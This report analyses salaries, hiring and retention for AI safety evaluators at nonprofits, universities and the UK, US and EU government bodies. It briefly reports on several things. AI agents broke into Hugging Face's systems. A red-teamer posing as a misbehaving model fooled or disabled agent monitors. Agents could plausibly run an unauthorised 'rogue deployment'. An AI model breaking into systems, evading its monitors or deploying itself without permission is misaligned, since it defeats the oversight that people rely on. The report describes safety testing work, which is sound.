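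Employers can also hire some very able people without matching the highest offers. Roach and Sauermann (2022) followed 2,394 science and engineering PhDs from graduate school into industry. They argue that start-ups can recruit talented people who like working in a start-up, even while paying less than large technology firms. A nonprofit could likewise recruit researchers who care about independence, if there are enough of them to fill its posts.

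Data on AI researchers suggest that pay only partly explains their moves. The Becker Friedman Institute, an economics centre at the University of Chicago, summarised a study that tracked 42,000 AI researchers in the United States over two decades. Pay for the top 1 per cent of earners in industry rose from $595,000 in 2001 to $1.94 million later, in 2015 dollars. Pay for the top 1 per cent at universities rose only from $301,000 to $392,000.

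Top industry pay began to rise sharply around 2012, when neural networks became much better at recognising images, but moves from universities to industry accelerated only around 2017. If pay were the only cause, the moves should have accelerated sooner, unless researchers were slow to respond. Access to computing power and data may have become more important by then, because most universities could no longer afford the equipment for leading AI research, a problem that higher university salaries would not have solved.

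### What one more hire costs

An employer that has to raise pay to recruit someone often has to give its existing staff the same raise. Each additional person then costs more than their own salary. Suppose that an employer has N staff and pays each of them w. Its wage bill is C = wN, and hiring slightly more people changes the bill by:

dC/dN = w + N × dw/dN

The first term is the new person's pay, and the second is the cost of the raise for everyone else. Labour supply elasticity, e, is the percentage rise in staff divided by the percentage rise in pay, or (dN/N) ÷ (dw/w). The second term is therefore equal to w/e, which gives:

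**Marginal cost of a hire = w(1 + 1/e)**

| Labour supply elasticity | Cost of one more hire when pay is $300,000 |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | $900,000 |
| 1 | $600,000 |
| 2.15 (the Mexican estimate) | About $440,000 |
| 5 | $360,000 |

A hypothetical nonprofit has 35 staff who each earn $300,000, and it has to pay $400,000 each to recruit five more. If everyone gets the new rate, the wage bill rises from $10.5 million to $16 million. The extra $5.5 million comes to $1.1 million per recruit, because it covers $3.5 million in raises for existing staff as well as $2 million in salaries for the recruits.

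Here a 33 per cent raise increases the staff by 14 per cent, so the elasticity is only 0.43. The formula gives a marginal cost of $1 million at the original salary. The actual cost is $100,000 higher because the raise is large and the new recruits receive it too. With the Mexican elasticity, the same raise would attract about 25 people, at a cost of around $540,000 each.

The nonprofit could save $3.5 million by paying $400,000 only to the recruits. That may work if the recruits have skills that existing staff lack, or if the nonprofit already pays people very different amounts, as METR's wide salary range suggests METR does. Otherwise, existing staff may ask for the same rate or leave once they find out what the recruits earn.

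Raising everyone's pay may also keep some employees who would have left, a benefit the formula omits. If the raise keeps three such people, the nonprofit has 40 staff, compared with 32 without the raise. Its wage bill is $16 million instead of $9.6 million, so the eight extra people cost $800,000 each. An employer with high turnover should therefore count retained staff as well as recruits when deciding whether a raise is worthwhile.

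The cost is likely to be higher if several nonprofits raise pay at the same time. A nonprofit that raises pay alone can recruit from the others, which makes the supply of staff look plentiful. When they all raise pay, much of the money goes to people who already work in the field. Research funding can have a similar effect, partly raising scientists' wages instead of adding scientists.

### When a low-paid job leads to a better-paid one

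A low-paid job can still attract strong applicants if it improves their later prospects. A junior researcher at a safety nonprofit may publish under their own name, meet people who hire for AI companies and learn how to test frontier models. An engineer at a nuclear regulator learns what a reactor developer must do to get a licence, and US drug reviewers can take similar knowledge to the companies whose products they assessed.

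Suppose a graduate accepts $200,000 a year at a nonprofit for two years instead of $300,000 at a company, giving up $200,000 in total. If the experience adds $100,000 a year to their pay for the following five years, they gain $500,000, so the nonprofit job is the better choice even for someone who cares only about money. Labour donation cannot explain this choice, because the graduate expects to earn the money back later.

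The graduate has to leave to collect most of that gain, unless the nonprofit raises their pay to match. Sauermann and Roach, in *The Price of Silence*, make this point about scientists who accept lower pay to publish. Those who value openness for its own sake may remain cheap to employ, but those who publish to impress future employers "may require higher wages tomorrow", or may leave. An employer cannot easily tell the two groups apart when hiring, because both accept the same salary.

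A wider pay gap can make it easier to recruit junior staff and harder to keep senior ones. When AI companies raise their salaries, a few years of relevant experience at a nonprofit become more valuable as a route to those jobs, which could attract more graduates. The higher salaries also give experienced employees a stronger reason to leave. A nonprofit that receives hundreds of applications for a junior post may still find no one to lead a team. Posts that lead to few industry jobs, such as many in arms control, offer less of this career value to make up for lower pay.

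High turnover means more hiring and training. An organisation with 35 staff needs to hire about seven people a year if staff stay for five years on average, and 17 or 18 if they stay for two. Experienced employees spend time training recruits who may leave soon after they become fully useful. The organisation also keeps losing knowledge of particular models, laboratories or reactors, which matters a great deal to a regulator or evaluator that has to compare today's evidence with last year's.

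Experts who leave may also make less of their work public. In the study of AI researchers, those who moved permanently from universities to industry published 65 per cent fewer papers a year, according to the Becker Friedman Institute. They applied for or obtained far more patents, and their earnings rose by 63 per cent relative to those of people who changed jobs within academia. Young researchers drove the increase in moves, so universities lost many people early in their careers.

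## What the gap does to AI safety nonprofits and universities

METR has struggled to hire enough researchers, although it advertises salaries of up to $503,000 and donors have given it substantial funding. Business Standard reported that METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, had told Business Insider that the problem was talent rather than money. METR had around 35 employees at the time. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in the previous six months.

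Barnes may mean that very few people anywhere can do the work. Or there may be enough capable people, most of whom work for AI companies and will not leave for what METR offers. METR has roughly matched OpenAI's base salaries, but a mid-level OpenAI researcher who moved to METR would still give up about $606,000 a year. Barnes's remark therefore shows that METR can afford more staff at its current salaries, but not that candidates are indifferent to pay.

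METR would need far more money to match OpenAI's total compensation. If all 35 employees earned $394,000, the middle of METR's range, salaries would cost about $13.8 million a year, and $71 million would cover them for about five years. At $1 million each, the same money would last two years. These estimates overstate METR's payroll because operations staff earn much less than researchers. They also leave out other expenses and growth.

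METR could offer higher pay only to the people it most wants, without matching OpenAI for everyone, and it says it is willing to do this for exceptional researchers. If several candidates had turned down such offers, that would be good evidence that money is not the obstacle, but METR does not publish whether any have.

METR's top salaries were already high around 2024, when it advertised jobs testing models for dangerous abilities at $209,000 to $555,000. It had 20 employees in early 2024, according to TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*, and about 30 by April 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*. METR has grown while AI companies' pay has soared, but only by about 10 people in just over two years.

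Other evaluators lack money. Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on their donations, said nonprofits helping the EU's AI Office enforce safety standards needed near-term funding. It gave FAR.AI's team $500,000 to develop tests of whether models manipulate people, slightly less than the top of METR's pay range for a single employee. In CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, said of evaluators generally that "the problem, as always, is money". He and Barnes can both be right, because METR has raised far more than most evaluators.

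### Applications, offers and departures

METR does not seem to lack applicants. Its *Progress Report* (2026), covering March to June, credited "strong interest from candidates" for a series of hires, including researchers from top PhD programmes, an experienced chief operating officer and the founder of another nonprofit. METR also gave permanent jobs to some of its infrastructure contractors. It wrote the report for its supporters, so it had reason to emphasise good news, but the report does describe specific hires.

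Other safety organisations can receive hundreds of applications for one post and still leave it open for months. The people an employer most wants may not be among the applicants. METR offered a $21,000 bonus to anyone who referred a successful candidate for an engineering and research role, according to its *(Senior) Research Engineer / Research Scientist*, which suggests that advertisements alone were not reaching enough suitable people.

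The selection process may also put off people who already have good jobs. METR's process can include a coding test, take-home work, several interviews and a trial of about two days in person. METR pays for the tests and the trial, but an employee of an AI company has to find the time, and may have little reason to if their current job pays more. A shorter process would put off fewer people without any increase in salary, though METR would know less about the people it hired.

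There is much less evidence about offers and refusals, because safety nonprofits generally don't publish how many candidates turn them down, which employers those candidates choose or how much more they earn there. Exit surveys would help separate pay from other reasons for leaving, such as poor management or a wish for more computing power. Without them, most of the evidence about departures comes from well-known people who have explained their moves in public.

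Some safety experts have left AI companies for nonprofits. Barnes left OpenAI in 2022 after three years, partly because she thought a neutral organisation should develop tests of AI models. She told TIME she also expected to be more effective as a critic from outside. Miles Brundage left OpenAI in October 2024 and later founded AVERI, which designs standards for AI audits, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. Both founded organisations and could choose what those organisations did. A mid-level researcher who took an ordinary staff job would get less in return for the lost pay.

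Others have moved to AI companies. In June 2026, *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* (Hashim, 2026) listed three economists, Chad Jones, Anton Korinek and Alex Imas, who had recently left academic jobs for Google DeepMind or the Anthropic Institute. The philosophers Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Henry Shevlin had gone to Google DeepMind, and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, had joined OpenAI. These examples don't show how often people leave, and moves to famous companies are more likely to make the news than decisions to stay.

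Anthropic's experience suggests that a mission can keep staff when a rival offers more money. In 2025 Meta offered some researchers packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. According to Mint, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that his company kept its pay structure and lost only two employees to Meta, while OpenAI responded with bonuses and lost several dozen. Amodei was praising his own company at an investor conference, and he did not say how many people at each company had received an offer.

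Anthropic's staff also had a financial reason to stay, because they held shares in a fast-growing company. A nonprofit can offer an equally strong mission, but its staff give up much more money to work there.

Anthropic's stock market listing could help nonprofits recruit. Someone who has sold several million dollars' worth of shares can more easily afford to work for METR than someone who has just finished a doctorate. Most of Anthropic's staff still have shares to earn or face restrictions on selling, so any effect would take time.

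### Staff for mandatory audits

New laws could require many more evaluators than nonprofits currently employ. Irwin (2026) reports in *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* that too few people have the skills to staff the strongest proposals. Under these proposals, independent verification organisations would audit AI companies much as accounting firms audit listed companies. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas who teaches some of the relevant skills, told Irwin that very few people could answer the technical and governance questions involved.

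The amount of work depends on what a law asks auditors to check:

| Law or proposal | What it asks of auditors | Status in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Check companies against their own safety promises | Passed in July |
| Massachusetts, Mass Wins Act | Audit compliance every year and evaluate models for catastrophic risk about every four months | In conference in the state legislature |
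| US Congress, FRONTIER Act | Judge whether the largest developers' risk practices are good enough | Introduced, but unlikely to pass in the current Congress |

In September 2026 California Governor Newsom signed one law that sets standards for verification organisations and another that creates a registry of evaluators, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). He also asked a group of experts whether the state should require companies to let evaluators work inside them.

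Recent assignments give some idea of how many people the Massachusetts proposal might need. Six METR employees are working with access to Anthropic's internal systems. Apollo Research will have a team of six at OpenAI for four months, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi. If every evaluation took six people four months, and each company needed one every four months, each company would need six evaluators all year. Five companies would need 30, nearly as many people as METR employs, not counting staff for the annual compliance audits. Lighter evaluations would need fewer people, and a company with several models to evaluate might need more.

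Thirty people is still a tiny share of those who work in AI research, but it is hard to find people who understand frontier models, will work for an auditor's pay and have no financial stake in the companies they audit. Many of the best-qualified candidates have worked at those companies and may own shares in them. Such shares make them more expensive to recruit and can also create a conflict of interest if they join an auditor.

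In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit spent six days in total at OpenAI investigating, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). There was too much material for three people to review by hand, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than that of human researchers. More staff would have helped, but so would more time on site, which OpenAI controlled.

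A state could reduce competition between auditors for the same staff by introducing its requirements gradually. Representative Sara Jacobs told Irwin that a federal bill she was preparing would have the government do some of the work while the independent organisations grew. The government would then compete for the same staff, but its offers would be limited by federal pay scales.

If companies had to pay for mandatory audits, the fees could also fund higher salaries. But Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California assemblymember behind the state's new laws, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators' contracts with the companies can create a conflict of interest. METR avoids this by refusing payment from AI companies, though it accepts free model access and computing credits. It therefore depends on donors to fund raises.

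### Who leaves universities

Universities have been losing AI researchers to industry for much longer than safety nonprofits have, and their losses are much better documented. *Attention (and Money) Is All You Need* linked the publications of 42,000 AI researchers to US Census Bureau records of their employers and earnings. The linked data show who changed jobs, what happened to their pay and what they published afterwards. Industry employed 68 per cent of these researchers by 2019, up from 48 per cent in 2001, according to the Becker Friedman Institute.

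Top industry pay rose from about twice top university pay to about five times, while average academic salaries fell after inflation. Moving to industry raised pay by 63 per cent on average, far less than the gap at the top suggests.

The median age of AI researchers in industry fell from 39 to 37, while in universities it stayed at 42. Many of the young researchers who left universities went to companies that were at least 20 years old and had at least 1,000 employees. That group excludes OpenAI, founded in 2015, and Anthropic, founded in 2021. Large, established companies were therefore already drawing researchers away from universities before the recent competition between frontier AI companies.

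After leaving for good, researchers were 30 percentage points less likely to publish any papers, and they produced 530 per cent more patents a year. Patents make some information public, but a patent on a commercial product is a poor substitute for a paper on how a model fails. The researchers who move may also differ from those who stay, for example by being more interested in commercial work to begin with. If so, the change in their output is partly due to their own interests and not only to their new employer's rules.

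Some academics keep their university jobs and earn extra money elsewhere. The study found that AI academics were getting a growing share of their income from second jobs. Second jobs can help a university keep academics it could not otherwise afford, but may leave them less time for students. An academic who does paid consulting for an AI company also has a financial reason to avoid criticising it.

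The study covers AI researchers in general, so it cannot show how many safety researchers have left academia. But safety nonprofits recruit from the universities it describes. If the best young researchers leave before they become professors, fewer people can supervise the doctoral students METR would like to hire. Low university pay can therefore make it harder for a nonprofit to hire, even if its own salaries are competitive.

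In Hashim's comparison of more recent salaries, the median US professor of philosophy, political science or economics earns between $80,000 and $124,000, depending on the subject, and an entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times as much. Well-known professors such as Korinek probably earned more than the median, so their pay may have risen proportionally less. Hashim also thinks that access to the companies' work may have attracted them more than the money.

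### Whether safety work suffers when people join AI companies

A researcher who leaves a nonprofit for an AI company may do more for safety there. Company staff can study unreleased models, run larger experiments, change how the next model is trained, and build safeguards that outsiders can only recommend.

METR's work shows how much access can matter. In 2026 one of its researchers spent several weeks at Anthropic, posing as a misbehaving AI model to test the software that monitors the company's agents. The researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. METR also found that the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they could have read the researcher's notes. Both findings would have been very hard to reach using the public version of a model.

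Company employees usually don't have inside access to their employer's rivals. METR's first Frontier Risk Report drew on internal models and confidential information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded that AI agents at these companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without anyone's knowledge or permission, but could not hide a large one from an active investigation. A safety researcher at one company could not easily have made that assessment of the other three.

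Outsiders can also publish information a company has not yet told the public. In November 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. METR based this on about 11 weeks of internal data and employee interviews. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of the conclusions. He also accepted that the company's extensive redactions made METR's work harder for others to check, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

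Company employees have less freedom to speak about what they find. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three people, saying they had violated its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said publicly that they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, CNBC reported. OpenAI disputed Balesni's account. Even if the company was right about these cases, employees who fear losing their jobs and unvested shares have strong reasons to keep quiet.

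*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that companies should keep many details of their systems confidential, so publishing everything would be a poor solution. Independent auditors could examine the confidential evidence and publish conclusions that others can trust. This only works if some people with the skills to join an AI company choose to work as auditors instead.

Outside evaluators placed inside the companies get some of the access that employees have. The six METR employees at Anthropic have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems similar to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which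 METR may question in public.

Other evaluators have weaker terms than METR. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing part of an Anthropic risk report but needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Apollo can publish what OpenAI employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI will also choose which employees Apollo may speak to. Evaluators with these limits give researchers less reason than METR does to turn down a company job.

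The harm done when a researcher moves to a company depends on the post they leave. A company with a large safety team may gain little from one more person, while losing one of METR's six employees at Anthropic would shrink that team by a sixth. The loss is probably smaller when someone leaves a nonprofit doing technical research that the company also does and publishes. Evaluators and auditors have the strongest case for extra pay, because a company employee cannot do their job independently.

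### Shortages that pay would not quickly fix

Experienced research managers are scarce, and without them a nonprofit cannot make good use of junior recruits. METR looks for team leaders who can judge work on several different problems, notice early when a project is going wrong and explain the results to outsiders. Suppose a nonprofit has four such managers and each can supervise five researchers. Paying junior researchers more would let it hire better ones, but it could still supervise only 20.

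The shortage of managers is also partly a pay problem, because higher pay could bring one in from an AI company. A large raise would probably do the most good here, since one manager lets several other recruits do useful work. But the number of people who have led research on frontier models grows slowly, and an evaluator that hires one takes that person from another employer.

Training auditors takes time, whatever they are paid. They have to understand both how AI models work and how companies manage their risks, and few courses teach the two together. Irwin reports that training enough auditors may take longer than many supporters of the proposed laws realise. A state that promised high salaries today would attract more people to the profession, but it would still lack experienced auditors at its first four-monthly evaluation.

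Access to models can also limit how many evaluators a nonprofit can use. In many of its agreements with outside assessors, OpenAI approves each member of the research team, so even a well-paid, well-trained evaluator may have to wait for permission to start. Governments could remove this obstacle without spending anything on salaries by requiring companies to admit qualified auditors.

Visas further reduce the number of people a US employer can hire. A nonprofit that matched OpenAI's pay could still be unable to bring a researcher from Bangalore to Berkeley. Even METR's payments for work tests and trials are subject to visa restrictions. Foreign-born researchers are very important to the field, and in the university study, those from China and India accounted for almost all of the fall in the US-born share of AI researchers in industry.

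## How governments pay and hire AI safety experts

The UK government pays its top technical specialists in AI safety about £145,000 a year, or roughly $195,000. That is half the midpoint of METR's pay range and a fifth of what a mid-level OpenAI researcher earns, yet the UK has hired people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The US government has a similar pay ceiling but a much smaller team. The European Union pays less and hires slowly, and it left some senior posts vacant for months.

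The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, tests frontier models and researches their risks, but has no regulatory power. Its US counterpart is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until 2026. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department and tests models under voluntary agreements with their developers. The European AI Office enforces the EU's AI Act and can fine companies, so it needs lawyers and investigators as well as evaluators.

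### The UK technical allowance

A British civil servant's base salary depends on their grade. The AI Security Institute (AISI) adds a technical allowance for people with scarce AI skills, so it can pay them much more without raising pay for everyone else at the same grade. Its *Expression of Interest*, a 2026 advertisement for researchers and engineers, lists five levels. The last column applies AISI's pension contribution rate to each base salary.

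| Level | Base salary | Technical allowance | Total salary | Employer pension contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £39,850 | £25,150–£35,150 | £65,000–£75,000 | About £11,500 |
| 4 | £47,355 | £37,645–£47,645 | £85,000–£95,000 | About £13,700 |
| 5 | £61,620 | £43,380–£53,380 | £105,000–£115,000 | About £17,900 |
| 6 | £74,605 | £50,395–£60,395 | £125,000–£135,000 | About £21,600 |
| 7 | £74,605 | £70,395 | £145,000 | About £21,600 |

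At level 7 the allowance nearly doubles the base salary. Levels 6 and 7 have the same base, so promotion from 6 to 7 raises only the allowance.

AISI contributes 28.97 per cent of the base salary to an employee's pension and nothing on the allowance. If it contributed on both, its contribution for a level 7 researcher would be about £42,000 a year instead of £21,600. AISI gives no reason for excluding the allowance, but cost is a likely one. The main civil service scheme promises a retirement income based on past pay, so a pension on the allowance would commit the government to payments for decades after a researcher had left.

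The total at level 7 has not risen since 2025, when it consisted of a £68,770 base and a £76,230 allowance, according to IT Jobs Watch's copy of an AISI advertisement, *Research Scientist*. The base has since risen by £5,835 and the allowance has fallen by the same amount, so a level 7 researcher has gained only about £1,700 a year in pension contributions.

Pay at some lower levels has been flat for longer. In 2024 the AI Safety Institute advertised posts at levels 4 and 6 for £85,000 to £135,000. In 2026 level 4 still started at £85,000 and level 6 still ended at £135,000. Individual researchers may have moved up within their level, but new recruits were offered the same pay, which was worth less after inflation. OpenAI raised its range for at least one safety job during 2026.

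The AI Security Institute (AISI) appears to be worried about pay competition. In 2026 it advertised for someone to work on pay cases for senior staff, the technical allowance and retention. The advert, *AISI Pay and Reward Lead*, calls these "top priorities for AISI's Director and Chief Technical Officer". The job also involves collecting evidence on what other employers pay, which AISI would need to argue for larger allowances.

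The pay lead's salary is £44,620, less than a third of the top technical salary. AISI, like METR, spends its extra money on the people that AI companies are most likely to want. This keeps costs down, but a pay specialist or operations manager who can work anywhere in the civil service has little financial reason to choose AISI.

### Hiring without open competition

The UK civil service normally has to advertise its jobs and appoint the best candidate after a fair and open competition. AI researchers often expect to start work about a week after applying, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). The Commission, which regulates civil service recruitment, can allow exceptions under section 12 of the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act if the needs of the service justify them.

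In 2024 AISI asked the Commission for help, and the two piloted what the Commission calls "Class Approvals". AISI could recruit a small number of people if it met the Commission's conditions on the type of role and the method of selection, which had to include technical and behavioural interviews. As AISI reported back and improved its procedures, the Commission let it make more appointments. The Commission has since extended Class Approvals to other organisations. It also publishes the exceptions it approves for senior posts.

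The Commission considers the pilot a success, but its account doesn't include how many people AISI recruited this way or how long their recruitment took. The Commission also helped design the scheme, so it has a reason to judge it favourably.

People hired without open competition get less job security, because the exceptions that allow this cover only a fixed period. The AI Safety Institute's 2024 advertisement described the job as temporary and "not fair and open", with a contract of 12 to 24 months. A researcher who plans to return to industry may not mind, but one who wants a career in government would have to compete for a permanent post later.

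The AI Security Institute can also recruit from abroad more easily than most of government, because it accepts almost all nationalities for technical roles and sponsors visas. Security vetting partly limits this. Some posts require a clearance, which usually depends on at least two years of recent residence in the UK, or usually ten for the highest level.

### Who has joined AISI and who has left

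AISI had about 250 employees in August 2025, around 90 of them technical, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. A May 2026 New York Times story, republished in The Indian Express as *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, put the number at roughly 100. The Times may have counted only technical staff, since a well-funded institute would be unlikely to lose more than half its employees.

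Geoffrey Irving joined AISI from Google DeepMind. Jade Leung, formerly of OpenAI, became AISI's chief technology officer and, in September 2026, its vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). The Indian Express reported that many AISI employees had turned down packages worth millions of dollars at AI companies, and that some called their work a "tour of duty". These examples show that a government can recruit from the companies at a fifth of the pay, but not how many people declined to join.

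Besides salary, AISI offers its researchers ample computing power and, unlike any one company, access to several companies' models before release. Many academics lack both, so AISI may find it easier to recruit from universities than its pay alone would suggest. However, its researchers do not learn how the companies train their models, and they share much of their work only with certain companies and government agencies.

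Joining AISI can cost far more than lost salary. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who co-founded AISI and now chairs it, sold his stake in Anthropic after he joined, to avoid a conflict of interest. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and by May 2026 investors were discussing a valuation of $900 billion. A stake sold at the earlier valuation could have been worth up to 225 times as much three years later, before allowing for new shares. Hogarth told the newspaper that the choice had been "expensive" but right. Employees of AI companies may face a similar decision, and AISI's technical allowance could not realistically compensate them.

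AISI's retention rate would be better evidence about its pay than a list of well-known recruits, but the public evidence on departures is limited to a few individual moves. Friederike Grosse-Holz left for the European AI Office, and at least two of that office's staff moved to AISI in 2025. Peter Wallich, a senior adviser on AI risk, went to the Constellation Institute, a US nonprofit, according to GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*. None of these people left for an AI company, but there are too few cases to show much about where departing staff typically go.

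### The European AI Office

The European AI Office advertised salaries of about $55,000 to $120,000 in 2025, and its staff pay very little tax on them, Transformer reported, so comparing those salaries with AISI's before tax is misleading. A level 7 researcher at AISI on £145,000 keeps roughly £89,000 (about $119,000) after UK income tax and National Insurance but before pension contributions. If an AI Office employee on $120,000 paid a tenth of it in tax, they would keep $108,000. That is 9 per cent less than the AISI researcher keeps, compared with a gap of 38 per cent before tax.

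Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament who worked on the AI Act, told Transformer that these salaries would be good in almost any other sector but "don't compete" for AI experts. András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, blamed rigid pay scales. The AI Office has no equivalent of the UK's technical allowance to get around them.

Most new recruits also start on short contracts. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) invites applications for about 40 posts in 2027. All are for contract agents, who are temporary staff outside the permanent EU civil service. A contract lasts one year at first, and the Commission can extend it to six years in total. The posts are for lawyers, operations staff and paralegals as well as technology specialists, so fewer than 40 would go to technical experts. The posts also depend on the EU's 2027 budget.

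Applicants must be EU citizens and know two official EU languages. They register in a central database and may then have to take a computer-based test and attend an interview. Passing the test does not guarantee an offer. This procedure may suit a lawyer who wants to work in Brussels better than an engineer who already has a well-paid job.

Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce risks from powerful technologies, said that hiring took several months in 2025 and that some candidates took other jobs while they waited. A higher salary might have persuaded some of them to wait, but a faster decision would have cost less. Political pressure to balance nationalities across the 27 member states also slowed hiring. Siddhi Pal of Interface, a think tank, said that few Europeans had the right skills, and that many who did preferred to work in the United States or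 in European cities with more AI companies.

The office had more than 125 staff in autumn 2025 and planned to hire 35 more by the end of the year. Despite its lower pay, it had recruited 27 technology specialists in two rounds in 2024 and attracted Simon Möller from Google and Jan Brauner from the University of Oxford.

The office had more trouble hiring senior experts. In autumn 2025 it still lacked a head for its AI safety unit and a lead scientific adviser, although applications for the adviser's post had closed the previous December. The 2026 call covers neither job. Senior experts are probably the hardest to recruit on a fixed pay scale, because they have the best outside offers and the office cannot raise its pay in response.

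### Pay and money at the US centre

The US centre, CAISI, can also hire quickly. Its 2026 vacancy notice, *Member of Technical Staff, Frontier Assessment*, uses direct-hire authority, which lets an agency with a severe shortage of candidates skip the usual ranking of applicants and the preference for veterans. Posts are temporary but can be extended for up to four more years without a new competition.

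NIST has its own pay system, which groups grades into broad bands and links raises to performance. The notice covers bands ZP-IV and ZP-V. Applicants for ZP-V need a year of experience at a level equivalent to GS-14, so that band probably corresponds to GS-15, which has a maximum salary of $197,200. If so, a top researcher at the centre would earn almost exactly as much as one at AISI.

New employees may also have to serve a one-year trial, after which they lose their jobs unless the agency certifies in writing that keeping them is in the public interest. A researcher who gives up unvested shares in an AI company to join could therefore have neither the shares nor the job a year later.

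Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told a House committee in July 2026 that experts in AI testing were hard to recruit because they could easily earn more in the private sector. He wanted the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to have the resources to bring in talented people for "tours of duty", according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

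The centre's budget may limit it more than its pay ceiling does. Congress gave it $10 million in the 2026 fiscal year, the same as in the two previous years. That would pay 50 people $200,000 each, with nothing left for benefits, computing power or travel.

The US centre for AI safety has less funding than the UK's AISI, but the size of the gap depends on what counts as the US centre's budget. AISI had almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* (July 2026). In November 2026, the Associated Press put the US centre's budget at about one-eighth of AISI's, in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*.

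Transformer counted about $15 million for the US centre: $10 million from Congress and half of a $10 million loan spread over two years. The loan came from the Technology Modernization Fund, which finances government technology projects. The Associated Press counted only the $10 million from Congress. Mint's *AI oversight* gives AISI's annual budget as about £66 million, or $89 million at the exchange rate used above. That is 5.9 times Transformer's figure for the US centre and 8.9 times the Associated Press's. The Associated Press's own ratio implies a slightly smaller UK budget of about $80 million, perhaps because it used a different estimate or exchange rate.

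The ratio of eight better indicates how many permanent staff each body can support, because the centre cannot rely on a loan to pay salaries every year. The ratio of six better reflects what the centre could spend in 2026.

Both ratios may soon be out of date. In October 2026 the UK government announced another £120 million for AISI, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. If the money were spread over three years, it would raise AISI's annual budget to £106 million, about 14 times the US appropriation. A bill before Congress would give the US centre $20 million a year. The bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre will eventually need closer to $100 million.

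### Politics at the US centre

In April 2026 the Commerce Department hired Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, to lead the US centre. The White House removed him four days later, partly because of the administration's hostility to Anthropic, according to Transformer. Pay played no part in his removal, and his appointment suggests that the centre could attract someone from a leading AI company at a government salary.

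His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after about three months. The Commerce Department gave no reason, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?*, so his resignation is not evidence about pay or politics. Arvind Raman, who heads NIST, has been acting director since August. The centre has also lost other staff, ABC News reported. Paul Christiano, its head of safety from 2024 to 2026, evidently did not leave for a company salary. He remains an adviser but now mainly leads the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, according to Wiblin (2026), *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*.

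In June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of AI models, which may have made its pay problem worse. If AI researchers value publishing as the biologists in Stern's study did, the centre would have to pay more to remain as attractive as before, but the federal pay cap prevents it from doing so for its top staff.

The centre's independence is also in doubt. In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. The Associated Press later said that officials at the centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some people think this could bring the centre more influence and money. But researchers who choose government to assess companies impartially may be less willing to take a pay cut if they expect politicians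 to alter or suppress their findings.

In July 2026 Andy Burnham's new government decided to disband AISI's parent department, and Lionel Tarassenko, a member of the House of Lords, warned that such a reorganisation would take 12 months, Computer Weekly reported. AISI still got its additional £120 million three months later.

### What the UK–US comparison can show

The UK's pay ceilings for AI experts and other civil servants are almost the same, so they do not support higher pay as the reason the UK built a larger team.

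The same salary may still be more attractive in London than in San Francisco, because researchers in London may have lower-paid alternatives and so give up less by joining the government. But AI companies and AISI both recruit internationally. Xander Davies, the American who leads AISI's red team (staff who attack AI models to find their weaknesses), chose AISI over a technology job in San Francisco.

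The two bodies also differ in budget, political support, freedom to publish and stability of leadership. The UK has the advantage in all four, and a comparison of only two countries can't show how much each factor contributed. The UK's larger budget is enough to explain why it has more staff, but not how AISI persuaded senior people to leave OpenAI and Google DeepMind. AISI's access to models and influence in government are plausible reasons.

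The technical allowance may still be necessary, despite this comparison. Without it, AISI's top specialists would earn £74,605, or about $100,000, and many of them might never have applied. The allowance may have raised UK pay to roughly what the US already offered, after which other differences mattered more.

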